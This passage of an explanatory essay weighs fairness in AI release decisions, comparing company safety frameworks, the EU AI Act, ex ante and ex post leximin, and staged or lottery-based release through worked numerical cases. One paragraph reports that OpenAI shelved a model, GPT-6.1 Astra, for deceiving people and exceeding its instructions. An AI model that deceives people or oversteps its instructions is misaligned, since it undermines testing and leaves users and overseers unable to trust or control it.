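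Company policies take the same approach. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a system killed a few hundred people who all had the same rare illness, the harm would fall below that threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, also relies on levels of dangerous capability.

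None of these documents limits the yearly risk to an individual or a particular group. They also do not limit total expected harm, because a list of dangerous capabilities does not add up the smaller harms. A developer can test whether a model could help with a cyberattack much more easily than it can estimate how many people the model will harm. But a capability test cannot distinguish case A from case B, and it may miss the known group in case C.

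Ziosi and colleagues explain that organisations normally decide at the planning stage, before they analyse the risks, how much risk is acceptable. They cite a very strict safety goal from an international standard, that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Such a goal protects every individual, but it could rule out almost any widely used medical AI, even one that saves many more people than it harms.

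The EU's AI Act will require providers of systems it classes as high-risk to consider whether those systems are likely to harm children or other vulnerable people. ChatGPT's version for teenagers is a similar precaution. Neither sets the level of risk to a vulnerable group at which a developer should stop a release.

OpenAI's reported reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, deception and exceeding its instructions, did not concern the distribution of harm either. Supporters of ex ante fairness could endorse the decision because test results may understate the risks of a model that deceives people, which undermines any claim that everyone gains in expectation. Supporters of ex post fairness could endorse it because someone is likely to end up badly harmed if many people use such a model.

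### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also release a system to a few users first and extend access only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did something similar with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, when it published larger versions over several months while watching for misuse. Staged release lowers the ex ante risk for most people, because early use may reveal a problem before they are exposed to it, but it concentrates the risk on the early users.

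If the chance of harm in case B were 30% instead of 1%, and all 100 groups got the system at once, each would expect 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45. That is less than the 50 each has without the system, so everyone should prefer to hold back. If one group tries the system first, and its experience always reveals whether the system is harmful, the other 99 groups rise to 60 if it is safe and stay at 50 if it is not. Each of those 99 groups then expects 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57, while the first group still expects 45.

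| | Expected total | Lowest expectation of any group | Expected level of the bottom rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Release to everyone at once | 4,500 | 45 | 45 |
| Release to a known group first | 5,688 | 45 | 45 |
| Release first to a group chosen by lot | 5,688 | 56.88 | 45 |

Staging makes the release worthwhile on the utilitarian view. Ex ante leximin still rejects the staged release if everyone knows which group will go first, but accepts it if the developer will choose that group by lottery. Ex post leximin rejects it in either case, because a harmful system still leaves one group at 10. Staging with a lottery therefore makes the two leximin rules conflict, though they agreed when everyone shared the risk.

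Randomised medical trials also give people equal chances and then treat them differently. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that the trials are informative because of this difference in treatment. It cites the economist Charles Manski's observation that democratic societies usually prefer to treat equals alike ex post, but describes trials as a notable exception.

The comparison supports a pilot in which people understand the risk and agree to take part. It gives less support to testing an autonomous agent on the open internet, where it may harm strangers. A developer could also look for early users who would gain despite the danger, such as patients who would be at 40 without the system and at an expected level of 45 with it.

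In case A, the developer could start with 1% of the people in every group, identify the vulnerable group, and exclude the rest of its members. This is better than trying the system on one whole group at a time, which does not help the vulnerable group because all its members suffer the harm when their turn comes. Only 0.01% of the population would suffer the harm, instead of 1%, and each person's expected level would rise from 59.5 to about 59.9. Ex post leximin applied to individuals would still rule out the plan, since a few people would be certain to end up at 10. A rule that gives the worst-off large but limited weight could allow it.

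These benefits depend on the pilot revealing the harm in time. In case B at a 30% risk, the 99 later groups gain only if the pilot has more than about a 42% chance of exposing a harmful system. That may be realistic for a common medical error but is much less likely for a very rare one, since a pilot with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of revealing a harm that strikes one user in a million. A small pilot may also miss attackers who wait until the system is widespread, and dangers that arise only when very many people depend on it.
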